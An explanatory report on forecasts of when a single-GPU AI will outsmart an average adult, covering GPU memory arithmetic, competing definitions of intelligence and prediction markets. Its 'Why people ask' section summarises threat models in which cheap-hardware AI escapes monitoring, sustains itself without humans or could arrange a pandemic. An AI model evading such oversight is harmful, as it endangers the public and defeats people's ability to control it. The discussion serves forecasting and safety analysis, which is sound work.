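# When will an AI running on a single GPU be smarter than an average person? The forecasts and the evidence behind them

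## What the question asks and what one GPU can hold

Most of the AI systems people use through a website or an app run in data centres, on many chips wired together. Smaller ones run on a single computer with one graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once and has its own fast memory. The forecasting question is in what year one of these smaller systems will be smarter than a typical adult.

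"Smarter" is obviously hard to define, but "a single GPU" is ambiguous too, because people who say that one GPU is enough can mean three quite different things.

The question may be whether a suitable model already exists that anyone can run now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published a list of models that run on one top gaming card, with between 4 billion and 33 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that make up a model). Giving the same test to these models and to people can settle whether any of them beats an average person. The choice of test matters because, as Epoch AI warns, developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

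Or they may mean that the hardware would suffice if somebody had the right software. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Byrnes supposes that the method for building it has been common knowledge for about three years, and asks how much computing power it would then take to run. He thinks one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would probably be enough to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a far higher bar than the average person. His argument doesn't give a date, because the software could still be forty years off even if the hardware is already good enough.

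A much stronger claim is that one GPU could train such a system from scratch. Training sets the model's parameters, while inference is running the finished model. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain then does in a year of work. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. At the human ratio, a GPU that can run the system at human speed could train it in 20 years, and 240 such GPUs could train it in a month if the work divided perfectly. At Karnofsky's ratio, a single GPU would need several hundred million years.

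The forecasting question is only about running the AI, so it doesn't matter where the model was trained. Small models are usually trained in data centres. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made one of the models on Epoch AI's list by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model fits on a gaming GPU, but the larger one is far too big to fit.

### What a model needs from a GPU

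A language model handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, the GPU performs a long series of multiplications with the model's parameters, using the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The parameters have to stay in memory throughout, and the GPU has to read them again for each new token. So three properties of a GPU matter: how much its memory holds, how many bytes it can read from that memory per second (the memory bandwidth), and how many arithmetic operations it can do per second, measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second).

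The table shows one high-end NVIDIA product from each of the three classes of GPU on sale in late 2026. The memory, bandwidth and speed figures for the gaming card come from NVIDIA's architecture paper, those for the workstation card from NVIDIA's companion paper, and those for the data-centre chip from slides NVIDIA (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference.

| Class | Product | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak speed at 4-bit precision | US price |
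|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 1,676 trillion FLOP/s | $1,999 at launch; about $6,900 to $9,400 in autumn 2026 |
| Workstation | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 2,015 trillion FLOP/s | $8,565 at launch; $16,000 since August 2026 |
| Data centre | Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | up to 8,000 GB/s | 15,000 trillion FLOP/s | no public list price |

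The speeds are theoretical peaks for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second, exactly double the dense peak. That figure assumes the GPU can skip zeros, which works only if half of the model's parameters are zeros in the right places.

NVIDIA builds the gaming card and the workstation card around the same chip design, and their bandwidth is identical. For AI, the workstation card's higher price mostly buys three times the memory.

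Many people who ask the question picture an affordable machine, so the prices need some explaining. Epoch AI described the RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500, but that was before data centres began to absorb the world's supply of memory chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) puts the card at $9,400 in the United States in October 2026, using data from the hardware site TechSpot. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) gives a figure of about $6,900 from a different price tracker. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the method described in TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) uses the cheapest card in stock in each country, so its figure should be the lower one. Either way, the card costs more than three times its launch price. The workstation card has roughly doubled in price, as Nasir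 (2026) reports from NVIDIA's own US store in *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*. TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* cautiously reports an unconfirmed rumour that NVIDIA now sends all of these chips to its professional cards and that a new gaming flagship may not arrive until 2028.

### The arithmetic of fit

Whether a model fits is a matter of multiplication:

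memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by 8 turns bits into bytes. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter, and at that precision a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB, twice what the gaming card has. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but it also lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits the same model takes 16 GB, half the card's memory. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes 500 GB at 4 bits, which is more than any of the three products holds. At 2 bits it would take 250 GB and fit on the data-centre chip, but quality tends to suffer seriously. Epoch AI lists an estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which would take 900 GB at 4 bits. OpenAI has never published the number.

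Turning the formula round gives the largest model that each card could hold if nothing else needed the space:

| Card memory | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB (gaming) | 16 billion | 32 billion | 64 billion |
| 96 GB (workstation) | 48 billion | 96 billion | 192 billion |
| 288 GB (data centre) | 144 billion | 288 billion | 576 billion |

The context, which is the text the model is currently working on, also needs memory. The GPU stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. A model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number, needs about 0.26 MB per token, so a context of 32,000 tokens fills 8.4 GB. The 16 GB that the quantized 32-billion-parameter model leaves free on a gaming card would run out at about 61,000 tokens, or some 46,000 words, and in practice sooner,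 because the software needs working memory too. Other designs store less per token, but a model that only just fits on a card still leaves room for very little text.

Speed is a matter of division. If one person is using the machine and the model writes one token at a time, then

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so the gaming card has to read 16 GB per token to run the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. At 1,792 GB per second, it can generate at most 112 tokens a second, or about 84 words, roughly thirty times the pace of ordinary speech. The card also has to read the stored context, so with 32,000 tokens in memory the maximum drops to about 73 tokens a second.

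A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many blocks, called experts, and uses a small routing component to select a few of them for each token. Epoch AI's list includes Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has about 31 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. It needs 15.5 GB of memory at 4 bits, practically the same as the dense model, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token. But the card does less arithmetic per token and reads only about 1.5 GB, which raises the speed ceiling to nearly 1,200 tokens a second. Real software runs well below that ceiling because other delays start to matter at such speeds.

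The discussion so far has left out FLOP/s, which hardly matters for a single user. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the dense model needs 64 billion operations per token. At its peak rate, the gaming card could do enough arithmetic for 26,000 tokens a second, over two hundred times the rate its memory allows. Jacob Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, estimates that GPUs from around 2022 can do roughly 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. The card can use some of this idle capacity by generating several answers to the same question at once, because it can then compute a token for every answer each time it reads the parameters.

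The two formulas imply that a dense model that fills a card's memory runs at the card's bandwidth divided by its capacity. That is 56 tokens a second on the gaming card, 28 on the data-centre chip and 19 on the workstation card, which has three times the gaming card's memory but the same bandwidth. Speed matters for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Writing 10,000 tokens takes a minute and a half at 112 tokens a second and nine minutes at 19. Large memory on a single card therefore suits a mixture of experts much better than a dense model.

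### What counts as one box

A forecast about "one GPU" leaves several things open, including which GPU it means. At 4 bits, the largest model that fits ranges from 64 billion parameters on the gaming card to 576 billion on the data-centre chip, a ninefold difference. What counts as one GPU also depends partly on packaging. In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA joins two pieces of silicon with a link that carries 10,000 GB/s and counts the pair as one GPU. The classes of GPU also overlap. NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 in a workstation edition for machines with a single GPU and a server edition for data centres, both with 96 GB. It does not sell the card as a consumer product, but a dedicated enthusiast can own one, according to Engadget's *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*.

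A small market on the prediction site Manifold shows how hard it is to define a consumer-grade GPU. *At any point of time in 2027 a single consumer-grade GPU hits ...* is a bet on whether such a card will have an official price of $20,000 or more during 2027. The criteria include gaming, workstation and "prosumer" cards. In January 2026 the question's author confirmed that the RTX PRO 6000 counts as consumer-grade and that NVIDIA's H-series data-centre chips do not. In May a trader asked about the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product that he described as a personal workstation. The author excluded it and the rest of the B-series, then added that "consumer" is another word for gamer, which if taken literally would exclude workstation cards too. The trader objected that a consumer machine sits on a desk, runs off a household socket and does a person's daily tasks.

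The dispute matters because the ruling largely determines the odds. NVIDIA's store price for the RTX PRO 6000 would reach $20,000 if it rose by another quarter, while a gaming card would have to cost ten times the RTX 5090's launch price. The criteria refer to a launch price, however, so it's unclear whether a later rise would count. A forecast about single-GPU intelligence has the same weakness if its author doesn't name a card.

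A desktop machine can hold hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary system memory, enough for a model that no gaming card could contain, and software can pass the parameters to the GPU as it needs them. But a current gaming card receives data from the rest of the computer at about 64 GB/s, 28 times slower than from its own memory. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters uses 32 billion of them per token, or 16 GB at 4 bits. If all of that has to cross the connection, the machine generates 4 tokens a second. NVIDIA's slides list a link of up to 900 GB/s between the Blackwell Ultra chip and its companion processor, and at that speed the same model could reach 56 tokens a second. Some software reduces the traffic by having the main processor do part of the arithmetic, but then the GPU is no longer doing all of the model's work, and a strict reader would not count this as a single-GPU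 system.

The answer also depends on whether the model may search the web. Much of what a small model lacks is factual knowledge, and with web access it can look up what it has no room to store. People take some tests with a phone and others without, so neither rule is unfair in itself. But a search engine runs in someone else's data centre, and its results page may now include an answer that a much larger AI wrote. A system that relies on this help is not really running on a single GPU, because other machines do part of the work.

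Byrnes gives a speed with each of his estimates, human speed for the 2023 gaming PC and at least 20% of human speed for a gaming PC in 2033. At 20%, a day's work takes a working week, which is tolerable for writing a report but too slow for a conversation. On most written tests, a language model's speed is a problem only when the model has to write a great deal before it answers or when its parameters are stored in slow memory.

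### Why people ask

Byrnes gives four reasons to care how little hardware a human-level AI would need, and the main one is that it affects how easily such an AI could be controlled. Some people hope that regulation and monitoring will stop anyone from building or running a dangerous AI. That is more plausible if the AI needs thousands of expensive GPUs, which governments can find and inspect, than if it runs on a gaming PC. When he wrote, people had apparently bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, the top gaming card at the time, and most of the buyers seemed to be individuals. He thinks only extraordinary measures, such as totalitarian surveillance, could govern an AI that runs on such cards. High prices in 2026 slow the spread of new cards but don't affect the ones people already own.

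His other reasons are more specialised. An AI that needs little hardware could more easily keep itself and a few robots running without human industry. It would also disprove the claim that human-level AI needs an impossible amount of computing power. Finally, some argue that inventing AGI early is safer because there would be fewer chips for it to run on at once (the "compute overhang"). If a gaming PC is enough, the world has had far too many chips for years, which leaves that argument weak.

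Byrnes doubts that being able to train a model on one GPU matters much for control. If training took more hardware, a government could at least watch the few firms able to do it. But he expects the parameters of any trained model to leak sooner or later, and adapting a leaked model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

The main objection to asking this question is that larger systems will always be smarter. If a gaming PC can match a person, a data centre can far surpass one, so what matters is the balance of power between careless individuals and large, hopefully responsible organisations. Byrnes answers that greater power helps only if those who have it protect everyone else, and he thinks there is a good chance they won't. They may fail to coordinate, attack may be easier than defence, or they may not try. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens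 more dangerous in order to study them, and which the world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not banned. The existence of a cleverer AI elsewhere does not change whether a given AI is capable of arranging the release of a new pandemic.

This seems right, but the argument is about AI at von Neumann's level. Byrnes picks that level because it is roughly where a machine could devise and carry out such a plan, which an average adult could not do. So a single-GPU system that only surpasses the average person would not yet be the danger he describes, though it would run on hardware that nobody can currently count.

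## What counts as smarter than an average person

An average adult is a far lower standard than Byrnes's von Neumann, but a forecaster still has to turn it into a test that a machine can pass or fail. People have tried fixed lists of tasks, votes, contests before judges, profiles of mental abilities and IQ scores. They differ in who the average person is, and several don't involve an average person at all.

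### A fixed list of tests

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, put the best-known list to forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, and about 1,700 of them had answered by October 2025. An early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets out four things that a single system must do, all supposedly easy for "a typical college-educated human":

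- Pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the level that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The bottle wouldn't fit in the bag because it was too big", the reader has to work out what was too big.
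- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system has to work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours' worth of play.

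The system must also be "unified", which means, for example, that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

The human standard here is a college-educated adult, but most adults don't have a college education. The standard is also inconsistent, because the maths requirement is the 75th percentile on the SAT. Three quarters of the students who take the test score below that, so it can hardly be easy for a typical one.

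None of the tasks takes longer than the 100 hours of play, and none tests physical skill or whether the system remembers what it learned a month earlier. A developer could pass by training an existing model further on SAT-style maths, Winograd schemas and this one game. The result would still be a single network, so it would probably count as unified, even if the extra training had made it worse at everything else.

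A capable system can also fail to meet the list's criteria for reasons that have little to do with its ability. A chatbot that refuses to discuss chemical weapons, or multiplies two long numbers instantly, reveals in a Turing test that it is a machine. And if a model was trained on much of the web, its training data very likely includes more than ten SAT papers.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted all but the Atari game of the four tests as met in a February 2026 post. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, while the question requires one system to pass all four. A newer model could presumably pass those three, so the main thing missing may be someone willing to run the tests under the stated conditions.

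More recent game-based tests have a similar weakness. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with the neutral set, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues more generally that doing well on individual, often well-known tasks is different from being intelligent. I think that's right, but a forecaster has to settle the question with some finite set of tasks, so the complaint comes down to how wide and how unfamiliar that set should be.

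### Votes and judges

The Manifold market *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"* was to be settled by a vote instead of a list. It ran until the end of 2025, when its creator was to hold a one-week poll on whether such an AGI "currently exists". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said in a podcast interview that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. Amodei was describing the impression a conversation leaves, but the market applied his phrase to AGI. One trader objected that conversational skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

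Nobody defined "generally educated human". When a trader asked whether finishing high school was enough, the person who replied suggested the median US citizen but conceded that voters would interpret the phrase for themselves. Voters could also decide whether perception, physical skill or learning over weeks mattered. One trader complained that language models couldn't count small objects in a photo or pilot a drone, but acknowledged that these might not be cognitive tasks.

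People might vote for a fluent model because it is pleasant to talk to, or against a very able one because their expectations have risen. Some traders bet on the second outcome. One bought NO because they thought too few people would admit it had happened. Another predicted that people would refuse to call the AI of late 2025 AGI, though they would have done so if they had seen it earlier. At least one trader bought YES at 61%, but the price was 7% in the market's final weeks, even though the models had improved in the meantime.

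Blind judging removes most of this prejudice. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market by Jacob Pfau, describes an exam in which three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and three people for two hours. The interviewers choose questions that favour the people and can make up new ones as they go. A neutral third party then marks the answers without knowing whose they are. Everyone may use the internet but may not consult other people or AI systems, and the administrators should try to remove AI-written answers from search results. Otherwise, a single-GPU system could use answers written by a larger AI running in a data centre.

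The three people are graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from top-25 research universities, so a machine could outscore nearly every adult and still fail. The criteria also don't specify whether it must outscore all three students or only one. Two hours of exam questions can't test whether a machine learns over weeks, and the questions suit a language model well because so much has been written about all three subjects. If nobody holds the exam, the market pays out according to Pfau's own estimate of whether an existing system could pass.

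Replacing the students with randomly chosen adults would give a fair test of the question in this report's title, though it might still be hard for an AI to pass. Interviewers who wanted to help the adults would probably ask about things that people do easily and machines do badly, such as counting the objects in a cluttered photo, rather than about physics. The stronger of the two Metaculus questions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies, includes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio. Its tasks need only be achievable by "at least some humans", so it doesn't use a typical person as the standard.

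### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or beats a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among smaller components, and a total score of 100% means AGI.

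| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
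| Memory storage | Keeping new information over time | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Memory retrieval is worth ten points, six for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and four for not making things up. Both models got four for fluency and none for accuracy. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts taken without web access. The memory storage questions cover more everyday tasks, such as recalling yesterday's grocery list or the ending of a novel draft that the user shared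 the day before, and neither model scored any points on them.

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its machine scores from the same table. The 57% is the score of a model from August 2025, so it does not represent the current state of the art. Anyone can produce a newer score, because the definition specifies tasks and lets graders use the best tests available. Two graders may therefore reach different totals. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a score only if it comes from Hendrycks and colleagues or from a third party that grades comparably.

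"Well-educated" here means having mastered everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and an integral with an unknown constant. Most adults would lose points on both, so a machine could score well under 100% and still be smarter than an average person. How far under is unclear because the table has no score for an average adult, though some of the component tests do have human averages. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for people.

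Google DeepMind has proposed a way to fill this gap. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also divide intelligence into ten faculties, but they would test people as well as machines. Under their protocol, quoted in the blog post *On Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), evaluators give the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults, then find each system's place in the human distribution for each ability. Of all the standards here, this one comes closest to the question as most people would understand it. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the tests, so in March 2026 much of the measurement was still to be done. An earlier DeepMind scheme compares AI with skilled people instead because, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers hire specialists and not random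 members of the public.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the Hendrycks definition leaves out six of the sixteen broad abilities in the underlying theory of human intelligence, all of them physical or sensory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a machine with perfect reasoning and no body scores 0.5 out of 1, the same as a machine that is mediocre at everything.

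The Hendrycks definition counts vision and hearing, which lowers the scores of the many small models that handle only text. A text-only model loses 20 points for visual and auditory processing and another 8 for the parts of working memory that use images or sound, so it can't score above 72% however well it reasons.

High scores can also hide workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can keep a long history in its context, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Keeping a long history works less well on one gaming card, where the 32-billion-parameter model from the previous section ran out of memory at about 46,000 words, less than most novels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition leaves it unclear whether an AI must show initiative or only do tasks on request.

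### Why an IQ score does not carry over

IQ tests look like the obvious solution, because they define the average person exactly. A publisher gives the test to a large sample of people who resemble a country's population, then sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score for the age group) ÷ standard deviation for the age group

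A model that answers more questions correctly than the average person in the sample gets an IQ above 100. Because a model has no age, someone has to choose which age group to compare it with. Older people tend to do worse on abstract puzzles, so the same answers earn a higher IQ when compared with those of 70-year-olds than with those of 25-year-olds.

The bigger problem is that the score also implies something about abilities the test doesn't measure. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If two sub-tests have a correlation of 0.6, people who score 30 points above average on one will typically score 18 points above average on the other, because 0.6 × 30 = 18. An hour of puzzles can therefore support a reasonable guess about a person's other abilities.

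Guessing other abilities from a test score relies on data from people, and it fails badly for GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with those results would have a neurological disorder. A model can do very well on every item of an IQ test and still be hopeless at something that nearly everyone with the same score does easily.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that a range of AI abilities increases closely with the amount of computation used in training, so models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. This helps rank models against each other but doesn't show how they compare with people. And if every model scores zero on some ability, correlations among the other abilities contain no information about it.

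The format of the questions also matters far more for machines than for people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common IQ test, the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people when they see the pictures, but score 15 to 40 points higher and overtake most people when they get a text description. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' weakness is in seeing, not reasoning, and mention an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic and found that scores fell sharply. They may well be right, but the human norms come from people who had to look at the pictures, and whoever writes the description has already solved part of the puzzle by deciding which shapes and positions to mention.

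Cheating, deliberate or not, can also inflate a model's IQ score. IQ publishers keep their questions secret because a score is meaningless if the test-taker has seen the answers, but a model's training data may include questions posted online. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material very close to a test, and they advise evaluators to reword the questions or use similar new ones. This only partly solves the problem, because matrix puzzles follow a limited set of rules. A developer could generate millions of them and train a small model to do little else. That model might get a high score without having seen the answers, yet still be unable to plan a holiday.

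### Adding the abilities up

Even perfect measurements of each ability would leave open how to combine them. Take an invented machine, with each ability expressed as the percentage of adults it outperforms:

| Ability | Adults outperformed |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 98% |
| Written mathematics | 90% |
| Reasoning in text | 54% |
| Visual reasoning | 7% |
| Learning over weeks | 1% |

Three sensible rules give three different verdicts:

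| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the abilities | 50% | Exactly as smart as the average person |
| Weakest ability | 1% | Far less smart |
| Share of abilities above the median | 3 out of 5 | Smarter |

Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores across different abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this treats abilities as interchangeable, so a high score in one can hide the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage, yet still earns nine points towards general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could reach 90% overall while having a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

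A mean also depends heavily on which abilities it includes. GPT-5 scores 36 of the 40 points (90%) for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 21 of the 60 points (35%) for everything else. It will therefore seem very clever to people who think of intelligence as what schools examine, but not if they also count memory and the senses.

Judging a system by its weakest ability prevents strong abilities from hiding weak ones. Khoja and Hiscott lean towards this approach, writing that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* requires parity across the full profile of abilities, and finds that the 2025 models do not pass. According to Enterprise DNA, DeepMind's threshold also requires AGI to match the median person in all ten faculties.

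Most people would fail under this rule, though. If abilities follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in eleven is above the median in all ten. Those who fail would include many people whom everyone regards as clever, and a blind person would fail on visual processing alone. It seems odd to hold a machine to a standard we would never apply to each other, at least when asking whether it is smarter rather than whether it can replace a person at everything.

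Counting the abilities in which the machine is ahead gives a more favorable result, but the count depends on how the list divides them. If the invented machine's learning over weeks is split into learning facts and learning procedures, it leads in three of six abilities, a tie. If mathematics is split into algebra and geometry instead, it leads in four of six. Real lists involve the same kind of choice. The theory of human abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

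## What prediction markets, surveys and experts have forecast

As of October 2026, there appears to be no prediction market, forecasting site or survey question about when an AI running on one GPU will be smarter than an average person. Such a question would need to limit the system to one GPU, use a typical adult as the standard and ask for a year. Several existing questions meet one or two of these conditions.

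### Questions that limit the hardware

Of these forecasts, a small Manifold market about image generation has the clearest hardware limit. *Open "Nano Banana Pro"‑Level Model on a Gaming GPU by 2028?* resolves yes if, before 2028, somebody releases an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that runs on a single consumer GPU and roughly equals Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. The market doesn't compare the model with people, and a model can generate good images without being intelligent in other ways. Its price implied a 48% chance after three people had traded a total of 35 mana, Manifold's play money.

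In *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?*, Haiku (2025) asks Metaculus forecasters about an AI whose general abilities roughly equal or exceed human intelligence. That is much closer to the right standard, but the hardware limit is different. The developer may spend at most $100,000, in 2025 dollars, on hardware and electricity for the final training run. The developer must use hardware that individuals can buy, not rented cloud computers, but may use any number of devices within the budget.

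Haiku values the hardware at its market price when the developer uses it. At the RTX 5090's launch price, $100,000 would buy 50 cards. At autumn 2026 prices it buys between 10 and 14, so the memory shortage has made the condition much harder to meet.

The limit applies to training because Haiku wants to know whether governments could control AGI by controlling the supply of chips, which won't work if small groups can train an AGI themselves. A YES would come close to answering the single-GPU question too, since a model trained on a dozen gaming cards could probably run on one. We could infer very little from a NO, because the answer would still be NO if a company spent $50 million in a data centre training a small model that outsmarted most adults while running on a gaming PC. The limit has one large exception, which lets a small developer spend under $100,000 adapting an open-weight model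 that somebody else trained at any expense, provided the original clearly wasn't an AGI.

In November 2025, 13 forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 5% chance. Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same wording and resolves the same way, stood at 56% that month, with 11 traders. It had been at 54% in July, with 10 traders, and only 50 mana was traded in between. The 262 mana traded in total is about a quarter of what Manifold gives a new user. Groups this small can easily differ by 51 points, and neither figure deserves much trust.

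Haiku will annul the question, which cancels the bets, in two situations. One is that AI wipes out humanity or takes away its power before anyone has met the criteria. The other is that an advanced AI prevents small groups from building AGI, either on its own account or because somebody uses it for that purpose. The price therefore estimates the chance of YES only among the futures in which the question survives:

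price = chance of YES ÷ (chance of YES + chance of NO)

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance of a cheap AGI, a 50% chance of none and a 40% chance of annulment. The fair price is 10 ÷ 60, or 17%, so anyone who reads the price as the chance of a cheap AGI will overestimate it. Another clause has the opposite effect. If a cheaply trained AGI kills everyone, the answer is still YES, but traders have no reason to pay for that possibility because they wouldn't be alive to collect. Both sites use the same clauses, so annulment can't explain the gap between 5% and 56%.

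A third question is about computing speed, not a date. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asks how many operations per second a machine needs to match human mental ability at roughly human speed. The question can be settled only if, by 2075, someone has emulated a whole brain, passed a strong Turing test with an AI or built a machine that reaches parity with people, and someone has also published an estimate of the computing power that is accurate to within a factor of five. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes cites what appears to be the same question and adds that the figure applies five years after the first demonstration, which leaves time to make the software more efficient.

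On Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019), the median of 108 forecasts was 300,000 trillion FLOP/s when Byrnes looked in January 2023. By February 2025 it was 110,000 trillion from 122 forecasters, according to the Metaculus page by Anthony. The latest available value, from November 2025, was 160,000 trillion from 126 forecasters. Only 18 people joined in almost three years, while AI changed enormously.

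The November median equals the peak 4-bit speed of about 95 RTX 5090 gaming cards or 11 Blackwell Ultra chips, but the forecasters are extremely unsure. A quarter of their combined probability lies below 353 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifth of the speed of one RTX 5090, and another quarter lies above 54 million trillion FLOP/s. If the probability between the lower quartile and the median is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the forecast implies about a 31% chance that one RTX 5090 is fast enough and about a 40% chance that one Blackwell Ultra is.

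Those percentages probably overstate what the cards can do, because they are based on 4-bit arithmetic, the fastest kind the cards do, and a human-level system might need more precision. They also leave out memory, which limits a single-user machine far more than arithmetic does. Byrnes thinks the percentages are too low, because his reasoning about the brain suggests that the 2023 median was at least 3,000 times too high. He found only one person in the comments with a specific argument for such large numbers. He guesses that forecasters may have been picturing a much bigger version of existing language models, which would need a great deal of computing power because it would pass the test by brute force.

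Two more Manifold markets concern small models but compare them only with other models. In *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?*, eight traders expected in September 2025 that 1.83 GB, under 6% of a gaming card's memory, would be enough to match the model behind the first ChatGPT. *Can model 90% as good as o4-mini be created with open source* is about whether a hobbyist could nearly match a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model using an open-weight model from June 2025 or earlier and less than $500 of GPU time. In May 2026, eight traders put the chance at 18%.

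### Forecasts with no hardware limit

A forecast with no hardware limit gives an earliest date for a single GPU, as long as the standard is the same, because an AI on one GPU can't pass a test before the first AI of any kind does. The Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" is probably the closest existing one to ours. Forecasters predict a date, the standard is roughly a college-educated person, and far more people have answered it than any of the hardware questions.

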